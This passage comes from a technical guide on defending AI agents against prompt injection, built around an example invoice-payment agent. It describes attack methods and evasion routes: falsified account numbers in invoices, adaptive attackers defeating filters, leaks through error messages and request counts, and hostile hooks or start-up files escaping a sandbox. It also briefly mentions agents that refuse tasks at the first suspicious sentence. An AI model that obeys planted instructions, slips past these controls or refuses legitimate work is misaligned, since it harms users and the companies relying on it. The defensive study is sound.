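| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases. But two of those three gaps are only one or two tasks, and the two collections for Llama were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671). The evidence that more attacks can make a defence worse therefore comes mostly from the first row. The table is stronger evidence that a much larger collection didn't reliably help.

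The likely reason is that an attack tool is rewarded for each success, so once it finds an approach that works, it tends to reuse it everywhere. Both tools also reward variety to prevent this, but they measure variety in the wording, which can change without changing how the attack works. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of one approach may learn to resist it and remain vulnerable to others.

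To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring components. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how fully those components explained attacks from outside the collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's peaked early, then stagnated or gradually declined. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

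Their own system, PIPETTE, adds a reward for novelty:

$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and $E$ is the grade for how well the known components explain it. A reworded copy of an old attack has an $E$ close to 1 and earns almost nothing. On the same measure of coverage, PIPETTE's collection reached about 0.60.

PIPETTE then trains the agent with a reward that guards against timidity:

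$$r_{\text{defence}} = u\,(1 - a)$$

where $u$ is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and $a$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that stops at the first suspicious sentence scores 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker. The agent also learns to check, before each tool call, whether the latest text contains instructions and whether the call serves the user's request. Because the researchers planted the hostile text themselves, they could also compare how likely each word of the agent's output was when they told the model to ignore that text and when they told it to obey. The training favours words that are likelier in the first case.

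On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, PIPETTE reduced the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 0.5% of attacked tasks for Qwen3-4B, and from 13.5% to 0.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without an attack, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 tasks, up from 60 before training.

Attackers that kept rewriting their attacks did better. With around 250 tries per task, they succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks after the training, depending on the model and the search method. The worst case was GPT-OSS-20B, where the more successful search method succeeded on 37 tasks before the training and 4 after it.

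The sample of 40 tasks is small, so each task moves the result by 2.5 percentage points. It is also unusual, because the researchers chose tasks on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore describe known weak spots and are a poor guide to how often an average task would fail. The model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters. The more successful search is based on the one Nasr and colleagues used, and against an 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign model it succeeded on only 12.5% of the 40 tasks. Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% against a 70-billion-parameter version, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the attacks. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but a stronger attacker would probably do better against PIPETTE as well.

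### Rates that developers publish

Developers now report injection rates in system cards, the documents they release with a model. The figures below come from 2026 cards. VentureBeat reported those for Claude Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported those for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

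| Model | Setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with extended thinking | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Indirect injection test by the security firm Gray Swan | 1 | Unclear | 0.2% |
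| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August update) | OpenAI's own indirect tests | Average over all attempts | Unclear | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker | Average over all attempts | Unclear | About 0.05% |

Rows from different tests can't be ranked against each other. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 3.77% in OpenAI's indirect tests, but on Gray Swan's test, according to Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. Comparisons within one test are more useful. On Gray Swan's test, the rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, a real improvement if the test is sound.

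The number of attempts matters because anyone can email the invoice company again. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For Opus 5, with $p$ at 0.2%, that gives 3.0% for 15 attempts. The measured rate was 2.0%, which suggests that failures cluster in certain scenarios and that repeated attempts help an attacker less in the others. This is still ten times the rate for one attempt, so the single-attempt rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can send an invoice every day.

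The true success rate for browser attacks could also be above zero, even though none of the 129 test scenarios succeeded. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in 20. They aren't a random sample, since real attackers will look for whatever the test left out.

System cards also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out a month after the GPT-5.6 update, so a company needs the figures for the model it runs. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking a vendor how many distinct techniques it tested, what the results were against an attacker with hundreds of tries, and what share of normal work the agent still completed.

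### What a flag is worth

Suppose one document in 10,000 is hostile, and a classifier catches 95% of hostile documents while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. (These rates are illustrative.) Out of 10,000 documents it will catch the hostile one 95% of the time and wrongly flag about 100 others. The chance that a flagged document is hostile is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.94\%$$

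More than 99% of the flags are false alarms, even though the classifier seems accurate. That share depends heavily on how common attacks are. If someone were targeting the company and one document in 100 were hostile, about half of the flags would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate also helps. At a rate of 0.1%, with one hostile document in 10,000, about 9% of flags would be correct.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the harness does with flagged text. The invoice company receives 300 invoices a month, so it would get three false alarms. If a clerk spends ten minutes on each, the checks take only half an hour a month. If the harness deletes flagged invoices instead, three honest suppliers go unpaid every month, and the company loses roughly 100 good invoices for each hostile one.

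False alarms add up quickly if the harness screens every tool result. Suppose the agent reads 20 pieces of text for each invoice, and each has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per invoice is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. That would interrupt 55 jobs a month and take nine hours of a clerk's time. The company should therefore screen each outside document once, when it arrives, and not again each time the agent reads something derived from it.

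Studies differ on how much a classifier reduces the number of legitimate tasks an agent completes. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard nearly halved that number for an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro. A study by He and colleagues tested the same classifier and found no loss with Qwen3-4B and a drop of about five percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B. Both studies used AgentDojo, so different thresholds or ways of handling flagged text might explain the gap. A company should run any classifier on a few months of its past invoices before letting it block anything.

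During an attack, deleting a flagged document also deletes the useful data in it. Under one fixed attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0.24%, but the agent finished only 16.2% of the users' tasks, compared with 31.9% with no defence and 58.1% after PIPETTE's training. This loss matters for an assistant that must read a shared calendar where a stranger has planted text. It matters less for the invoice agent, because a person ought to check an invoice with planted instructions before anyone pays it.

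### Whether filters are worth having

The main argument for filters is that they take little effort to use. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but they still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Many attackers will reuse attacks they found online. A filter can also provide a warning, which model training can't. For example, if a filter flagged five invoices from one new sender in a week, that would be a good reason to block the sender and look at what else has arrived.

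The opposite worry is that a company will believe the filter's advertised success rate and relax a more important control. If the vendor reports that the filter stops 99% of attacks, a manager may decide that payments over £5,000 no longer need approval. That would replace a rule that applies whatever an email contains with a filter whose success rate was measured on somebody else's attacks. The results from adaptive attacks show how far that rate can fall, and the company wouldn't notice, because the filter doesn't report the attacks it misses.

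Both arguments are partly right, but the danger of false confidence comes more from the decisions people make because of the filter than from the filter itself. The invoice company can still benefit if it installs the filter and leaves its permissions and payment rules unchanged. Flagged invoices should go to a clerk, who sees the page as an image next to the supplier's record. When the company calculates the most it could lose without anyone approving a payment, it should assume that the filter catches nothing, so the figure stays at £20,000 a day.

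## Keeping untrusted text away from privileged actions

If the company assumes that its filter catches nothing, it has to expect hostile text to reach a model and sometimes steer it. It can still prevent harm by designing the system so that a steered model cannot cause a harmful action. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The rule covers the agent's replies as well as its tool calls. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can meet it with current models, so their designs limit what an agent can do.

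The company's payment policy already does this for one tool. The designs below are meant to do it for every tool at once by controlling where untrusted text can go.

### Two models instead of one

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent in two. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them. If Priya asks for a summary of the latest email, it goes like this:

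1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1`, and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the text for Priya.

A hostile email can produce a misleading summary, but the model with the tools never reads the email or the summary. Willison allowed one exception, which lets that model read answers the controller can verify, such as one category from a fixed list.

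He called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also assumes that everything the user types is trustworthy, which is wrong if an attacker persuades them to paste in malicious text.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list this design as one of six patterns and match the patterns to ten example applications. Each pattern restricts the agent in a different way.

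| Pattern | What it forbids | Tasks it suits | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Feeding tool results back to the model | Customer service with a fixed menu of actions | Very little, unless it is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | Adding tool calls after reading outside data | Database questions, email and calendar requests | Change the contents of a planned call, such as an email's body |
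| Map-reduce | Giving tools to the models that read documents, or passing on their answers unchecked | Screening CVs, recommending products from reviews | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that has tools | Booking assistants, coding agents | Falsify a value that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | Any step outside a program written beforehand | Booking assistants, email and calendar requests | Falsify a value that the program uses |
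| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt in the input after the system has acted on it | Customer service, medical information | Influence the first action |

Map-reduce fits the invoice agent best. A separate model without tools reads each invoice and fills in a few fixed fields, and software checks that the amount is a number. Hidden text in one invoice then can't affect how the agent reads another. The remaining steps are the same every day, so a programmer can write them as ordinary code. The company needs a planning model only for varied requests, like those Priya types.

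### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) pointed out a flaw in the two-model pattern and introduced CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw with the paper's example. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. If an attacker has tampered with them, the model may return the attacker's address, and the controller will send the document there even though the privileged model planned the right steps.

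CaMeL has three parts. The first is a privileged model that writes a short program from the user's request alone, in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
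send_email(address, document)
```

The second part is a quarantined model that carries out the `extract` steps. It has no tools, and its answer must fit a stated format, such as an email address.

The third part, and the main addition, is an interpreter that runs the program line by line and records the sources of each value. For example, it records that `address` came from `notes`, which other people can edit. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks that tool's policy. The policy for `send_email` might require a trusted recipient, so the interpreter would stop and ask the user about an unknown address. The interpreter also tracks who may read each value, so a policy can block sending a confidential document to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

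This arrangement also improves privacy. The company that hosts the privileged model sees only the user's request, and extraction is easy enough that a smaller model on the user's own machine may be able to do it.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL's guarantee covers tool calls. If the interpreter works correctly, untrusted data can't add a step to the program or reach any argument that the policy reserves for trusted data. Even persuasive hostile text can't change this, because no model decides what to allow.

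The guarantee doesn't cover arguments that the policy doesn't restrict. In Ji and colleagues' smart-home test, the attacker used such an argument to gain access to the front door. A policy that accepted only IDs from the owner's records would presumably have prevented that. The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is honest, and it doesn't ensure that the text the user reads at the end is true.

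Information can also escape indirectly. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a program that repeats a harmless web request a secret number of times. Whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the requests, although the program never sent it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in how CaMeL handles retries. When a program fails, CaMeL gives the error message to the privileged model, which writes another program. The message may depend on untrusted data, but the new attempt starts with no record of that dependence. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this risk, but there is no formal guarantee that the censoring works.

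The loss of utility is large, and estimates of it vary. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, the agent completed 61.9% of its tasks, and attackers succeeded in 41.5% of attacked tasks. CaMeL reduced attack success to 0% but also lowered task completion to 30.9%. Part of that drop came from allowing three retries instead of ten to save money, and *Twin Agent* puts the completion rate in the original CaMeL paper at about 35%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

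Tallam and Miller quote a much higher completion rate, 67%, from the original paper. Utility probably depends heavily on how well the privileged model can write these programs, so a company should measure utility with the model it plans to use.

CaMeL's policies also cause some of the loss. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *The LLMbda Calculus* found that CaMeL completed 37.5% with its policies on and about twice as many with them off, though some attacks then succeeded. The paper's own system, Randori, roughly matched the higher rate with its policies on, and attacks on it succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. If that result holds on other kinds of task, much of CaMeL's loss comes from its particular policies and could be avoided.

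CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task required 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as it did with no defence.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's tracking is a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Every piece of data carries a label recording its source, and software uses the labels to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules formally and describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies them.

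A label has two parts:

$$\ell = (i, R)$$

Here $i$ is T for trusted data or U for untrusted data, and $R$ is the set of people who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive value of each part:

$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (\max(i_1, i_2),\; R_1 \cap R_2), \qquad T < U$$

For example, the company's price agreement might be trusted and readable by Priya and the finance director, while a supplier's spreadsheet might be untrusted and readable by Priya and the purchasing manager. A summary of both would be untrusted and readable only by Priya.

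The software then checks two conditions before a tool call:

1. If the call could do harm, the decision to make it and all its arguments must be trusted: $i_{\text{call}} \sqcup i_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup i_n = T$.
2. If the call sends data to a set of recipients $C$, each of them must be allowed to read it: $C \subseteq R$.

Each condition is useful without the other. The first lets the agent send out a confidential file, but only on a trusted instruction. The second doesn't stop an injection from making the agent send a message, but it ensures that the message contains only information its recipients are allowed to see.

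A simple agent fails the first condition once it has read a single email, because the email stays in its input and makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. If a result would make the input's label more restrictive, the harness stores it as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Otherwise, the model sees the data. FIDES therefore hides less than the original two-model pattern, which hides all outside data.

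FIDES also allows different conditions for different arguments. For example, a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but accept untrusted text in its body.

### Following a changed account number

The company's current payment tool doesn't accept an account number, so the older `create_payment`, which does, shows the labels at work. Suppose a thief emails an invoice for £4,200 in Northgate Paper's name, with his own account number on it. (All details are illustrative.)

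1. The mail tool returns the message, and the harness labels its text U.
2. The harness stores the text as `mail_1`. The planning model sees only that name, so its input stays at T.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model for the invoice number, amount and account number. The quarantined model returns the thief's account number with the rest. The harness stores the answer as `invoice_1` and labels every field U, because it came from `mail_1`.
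4. The planning model proposes `create_payment` with the amount and account from `invoice_1`. The decision to pay is trusted, since the model made it without seeing the email.
5. The policy engine looks up the label on the account number. The payment policy requires T, the label is U, and the engine refuses the payment.

Nobody had to recognise the email as fraudulent. The engine would also block a genuine change of bank, so an honest supplier has to get its new account number into the supplier database first.

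Paying Northgate Paper correctly is harder than blocking the payment to the thief. The agent should get the account from the supplier database, but it learns the supplier's name from the invoice. Under the combining rule, a lookup that uses an untrusted name returns an untrusted result, so the engine blocks the legitimate payment too.

FIDES gets around this by recording how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a fixed list carries a little more, and free text has no limit. For example, the company can require the quarantined model to pick the supplier from its list of 200 names, and write a policy that lets the lookup use that choice. A thief could still make the agent pick the wrong supplier, but he couldn't add his own account to the list. The amount also comes from the invoice, so the policy has to accept an untrusted amount and rely on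 the purchase order to limit it.

The database's own label needs care too. A new account number should be labelled U until it has passed the company's 30-day wait.

### FIDES in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using one fixed type of attack. After reviewing the results by hand, they counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against the full system, but Costa and colleagues excluded cases where an attack only altered some text or caused a message that the policy allowed.

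The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when no attack is under way. The last column shows the share of tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no policy | Basic agent with policy | FIDES with policy | Plan depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
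| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Averaged over the four task types, utility falls from 84% to 42% when the basic agent has to follow the policy, and FIDES recovers 8 points of that loss. Travel is the exception because the policy allows most travel tools to run on untrusted input, so hiding data only hinders the model. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

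These tests probably overstate how well the labels work. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. The invoice company has no list of the attacks it will face and could easily mark the wrong things as trusted.

FIDES also allows indirect leaks by design. If the agent sends a reply only when the company's bank balance is above £50,000, a supplier who receives the reply learns something about the balance. To prevent such leaks completely, a system would have to block almost every visible action after the agent had read anything confidential. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive, and most companies would probably agree.

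### Recovering lost utility on long tasks

A plan written in advance works badly for debugging, where each step depends on how the last one turned out. Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent for this kind of work. It pairs an Explore Agent, which reads the untrusted text but can't carry out privileged actions, with a Safe Agent, which can carry out those actions but can't read the text. The Explore Agent sees everything the Safe Agent has done so far and can send it a hint about the next step. The hint can be short because the two agents already share most of the context.

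The design relies on the observation that successful injections against recent models tend to be long, so Hu and colleagues limited hints to 100 characters for coding and 200 for AgentDojo. A detector screens each hint, and the Safe Agent receives a reminder to treat hints as information only.

The coding test used 232 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. Instructions planted in the bug reports told the agent to write a secret code to a file or delete a file. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent followed these instructions.

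| Test | System | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two models, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Twin Agent stopped nearly all of these fixed attacks without losing any utility. The version without hints is a weak comparison because it had to fix a bug without a description of it. On AgentDojo, performance on Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains on other tasks offset this drop in the average.

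Hu and colleagues then tested their own system with adaptive attacks. An automated attacker refined short hints against the Safe Agent, and a second injection told the Explore Agent to copy those hints word for word, which it did every time. In full runs, 11 of the 232 attacks (4.7%) succeeded. When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, no attack worked, and they conclude that the defense's failures were random. Random failures would still leave a company exposed if an attacker could file another bug report and try again. Even if each attack had a 4.7% chance of succeeding, all 55 repeats would fail about 7% of the time.

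Longer hints improved utility but also helped attackers, so raising the limit on hint length trades security for utility. On SWE-bench, Twin Agent cost about twice as much as the ordinary agent. Hu and colleagues say that Twin Agent comes with no formal guarantee.

Twin Agent has two other practical weaknesses. In the coding test, the Safe Agent read the repository directly, so hostile text in a source file would have reached it without passing through a hint. A short message can also be enough for an attacker who wants to change a fact. For example, a British sort code and account number take 14 digits, which fit easily into 100 characters. Twin Agent would be reasonable for a coding agent whose changes a person reviews, but the invoice agent should still get its account numbers from the database.

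### False facts in permitted data

None of these designs can verify whether permitted data is true. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) gives an example from a system called TACIT. A user asked an agent to book a hotel whose reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, so the user saw the attacker's recommendation. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack. The paper argues that the information controls did not fail, because the policy allows public reviews to reach the user.

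A company can write a policy that refuses untrusted values in a particular argument of a tool call, but it can't do this for data it needs from outside, such as the amount on an invoice. If a supplier bills for 50 boxes and delivers 40, every value will be correctly labeled as trusted or untrusted, but the payment will still be wrong unless someone compares the bill with the delivery.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

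Priya might ask the agent to read a supplier's email and do whatever it reasonably requests. No program written beforehand can do this, because the right action depends on the email. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* criticizes the two-model pattern, in which the planner can't see the values it handles, for this limitation. AgentDojo's banking tasks often require an agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these tasks because it can't distinguish them from attacks.

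Designers have responded by letting a small amount of information reach the planner. In FIDES, the quarantined model can determine whether an email requests a meeting, and the planner sees the yes or no. The quarantined model can then extract the details, which stay hidden from the planner. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* similarly replaces hidden variables with restricted data types. For the invoice agent, the quarantined model could sort each email into "invoice", "reminder", "query" or "other", and the planner would have a fixed procedure for each category.

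*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes one plan in advance, with branches and loops for what might appear on the screen. A quarantined model identifies which case applies from the screen's contents, and a separate check stops the task if it detects tampering.

Both approaches limit an attacker to choices that somebody anticipated, so each choice has to be safe even when the attacker makes it. If one branch pays immediately and skips the checks, an attacker who controls a single bit can trigger it.

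### Labels that spread

Labels only become more restrictive as data is combined. After a few steps, a summary of a summary may be labeled untrusted and readable by nobody, even if a single harmless sentence caused the restriction. This can quickly make an agent much less useful, as the basic agent's fall from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks shows.

Hiding data in variables slows the spread of restrictive labels. Costa and colleagues also mention a more permissive approach, which they left out of FIDES for simplicity. In this approach, software identifies the messages that influenced a model's answer, regenerates the answer from those alone, and labels it accordingly.

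A company can also raise a label deliberately, for example by marking a document as trusted after an injection classifier passes it. Costa and colleagues warn that this can weaken the guarantee, and the results against adaptive attackers show how much. Accepting a supplier's name from a fixed list is a much safer exception, because the company can write out everything an attacker could do with it.

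### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's designers say that prompt injection isn't fully solved, and that users have to write and maintain security policies and approve exceptions without tiring of the approval requests. Researchers also face some of this burden. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one of its benchmarks because CaMeL's interpreter and the policies written for each benchmark didn't fit the test setup. Willison admires the design but hopes for good defaults that would spare ordinary users this work.

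Tallam and Miller propose reserving CaMeL's full checks for the riskiest actions, much as the invoice company does with approvals, and writing common rules once for reuse across tools. Both ideas are sensible, but Tallam and Miller don't test how they affect CaMeL. In FIDES's AgentDojo tests, three general policies covered every tool, which is some evidence that short policies can work.

For the invoice agent, the label policy fits in a small table (the rules are illustrative and apply on top of the payment limits):

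| Tool | Condition on labels |
|---|---|
| `read_mail` | The decision to call it is trusted |
| `lookup_supplier` | The supplier's name comes from the fixed list |
| `run_code` | The program is trusted; the spreadsheet need not be |
| `create_payment` | The decision and the account number are trusted; the amount need not be |
| `send_reply` | The address is trusted, and its owner may read everything in the message |

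Writing such rules by hand is practical for an agent with five tools, but not for a general assistant connected to a hundred services. It will probably have to rely on its developer's defaults, with weaker guarantees than a narrow agent can have.

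## Isolating the agent's code, files and network access

The label policy lets `run_code` open any spreadsheet as long as the program it runs is trusted. The policy engine checks this before the program starts. Once running, the program can open files, start other programs and connect to the internet without making another tool call, so the policy engine can't check those actions. Even a trusted program can go wrong, because the model may have written a bug into it or a supplier's spreadsheet may exploit a flaw in the software that opens it.

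A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do because the operating system, or a layer beneath it, applies the same restrictions to every program inside. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, gives this as the reason not to rely only on checks of tool calls. Attackers often get around a list of allowed commands by having an approved tool start a restricted one. In Jing's tests, a simulated sandbox stopped most of the disguised commands that separation of duties had let through.

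### What a sandbox has to restrict

Programs do most things by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls files, memory and network connections for the whole machine. A sandbox can restrict which requests a program may make and what each one may reach. For the invoice agent's spreadsheet code, the limits might be (all figures are illustrative):

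| What to restrict | What could happen otherwise | Limit for the spreadsheet code |
|---|---|---|
| File reads | The code reads the payroll | The current invoice's spreadsheet, and the software needed to open it |
| File writes | The code plants a program that runs later, outside the sandbox | One output folder, empty at the start |
| Processes | The code interferes with other programs on the machine | Its own processes only, 20 at most |
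| System calls | The code exploits a flaw in a rarely used part of the kernel | Only the calls that spreadsheet work needs |
| Network connections | The code sends data to a thief | None |
| Credentials | The code uses a login that has nothing to do with the job | None |
| Computing resources | An endless loop slows every other job | One processor, 1 GB of memory, 60 seconds |
| Lifetime | Leftovers from one supplier's job affect the next | One job, after which the harness deletes the sandbox |

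Credentials are easy to overlook because a program often inherits them from the machine that starts it. NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with no credentials and adding only what the task needs, preferably through a credential broker.

A sandbox that runs for months accumulates downloaded code, cached logins and files from old jobs, which an attacker could use. NVIDIA suggests either creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding the existing one regularly, for example every week.

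### Four kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The start-up times below are rough because they depend on the machine and on how much software the sandbox loads.

| Kind | Shared with the host | Start-up cost | What a flaw exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions (Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap on Linux) | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | Almost none | A gap in the rules exposes whatever it leaves open; a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine |
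| Container (Docker) | The kernel, although the container has its own set of files | Usually a second or less | A kernel flaw can expose the whole machine, and so can a carelessly shared folder |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The host's kernel, but a second kernel handles most system calls first | Slightly more than a container; some programs also run more slowly | An attacker usually needs a flaw in gVisor and then another way past the host's own restrictions |
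| Small virtual machine (Kata Containers) | The hardware, and the software that divides it between machines | From a fraction of a second to several seconds | A flaw in the guest's kernel exposes that virtual machine; a flaw in the dividing software can expose the host |

NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation, because agents run arbitrary code by design and that code can attack a shared kernel directly. It considers gVisor better than a shared kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine. It also argues that virtualisation often adds little delay compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

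That argument is convincing for the invoice agent. Even if a virtual machine took ten seconds to start, 300 invoices a month would add only 50 minutes of delay, and nobody is waiting at the screen. The company can therefore use a new virtual machine for every invoice. A programmer whose coding agent runs hundreds of short commands an hour would probably keep one virtual machine for the whole session and accept that earlier commands leave some state behind.

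The kind of sandbox matters less than what the company connects to it. If the company attaches its whole shared drive to a virtual machine, an attacker can read the payroll files on that drive without exploiting a flaw in the virtual machine.

### Blocking the ways out

NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory for agents that run code. It bases them on its red team's experience and doesn't publish measurements of how many attacks each one stops, but each blocks a recognisable attack path.

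Blocking outbound connections by default stops hostile code from connecting to an attacker's machine to take commands or send out any data it can read.

Blocking writes outside the workspace (the folder the agent is working in) stops an attack from continuing outside the sandbox. For example, a command-line window runs a start-up file each time it opens. If sandboxed code could add a line to that file, the line would later run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. An attacker could also replace a common program with an altered copy, or change a settings file so that data goes to the wrong address.

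Configuration files need separate protection because many of them sit inside the workspace, where the agent can write. They can contain standing instructions for the agent, commands that start MCP servers, and hooks, which are commands the harness runs on certain events. The harness often runs these commands outside the sandbox. In a shared code repository, a hostile hook can affect everyone who downloads a copy. NVIDIA therefore says that people should edit these files by hand and that the agent should not be able to change them, even with a user's approval.

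File limits and network limits depend on each other. Suppose the spreadsheet code runs on a clerk's computer and has no network access, but can write anywhere. It can add a command to her start-up file, and the next morning that command runs outside the sandbox and sends the company's price list to a thief. If the code can write only in its own folder but has free network access, it can send out the folder's contents straight away and look for other machines on the company's network.

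With both limits in place, data can still leave through the program's output. The harness returns that output to the model, which could put it in an email, so the rules on `send_reply` still matter. A clerk might also open a spreadsheet that the code produced, and a macro or formula in it could connect to the internet from her computer. The harness should accept only plain values in a fixed format from the sandbox.

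NVIDIA also recommends sandboxing the whole programming tool, including its hooks and MCP start-up scripts, because many products isolate only shell commands. Codex, as Bolin described it, is one of these products.

For exceptions, NVIDIA proposes four levels:

1. Company-wide bans on sensitive files, which no user can override.
2. Free reading and writing inside the workspace, apart from configuration files.
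3. A short list of specific exceptions that the work requires.
4. Refusal of everything else unless a person approves it, with a new approval every time.

The software shouldn't remember an approval. If it did, a user who once allowed an edit to a start-up file for a good reason would also be letting a later attack edit that file without asking. But NVIDIA itself warns that people stop reading approval requests. Asking every time can work if the exceptions at level 3 cover nearly all routine work, so that requests are rare. The spreadsheet code needs no exceptions, and its sandbox should refuse without asking anyone.

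### Egress allowlists and the gateway

The harness, unlike the spreadsheet code, has to reach the model provider, the mailbox, the supplier database and the payment service. An egress allowlist names those addresses, and a gateway enforces the list:

1. The network gives the harness's environment no route out except through the gateway. A setting that merely tells programs to use the gateway isn't enough, because hostile code can ignore it.
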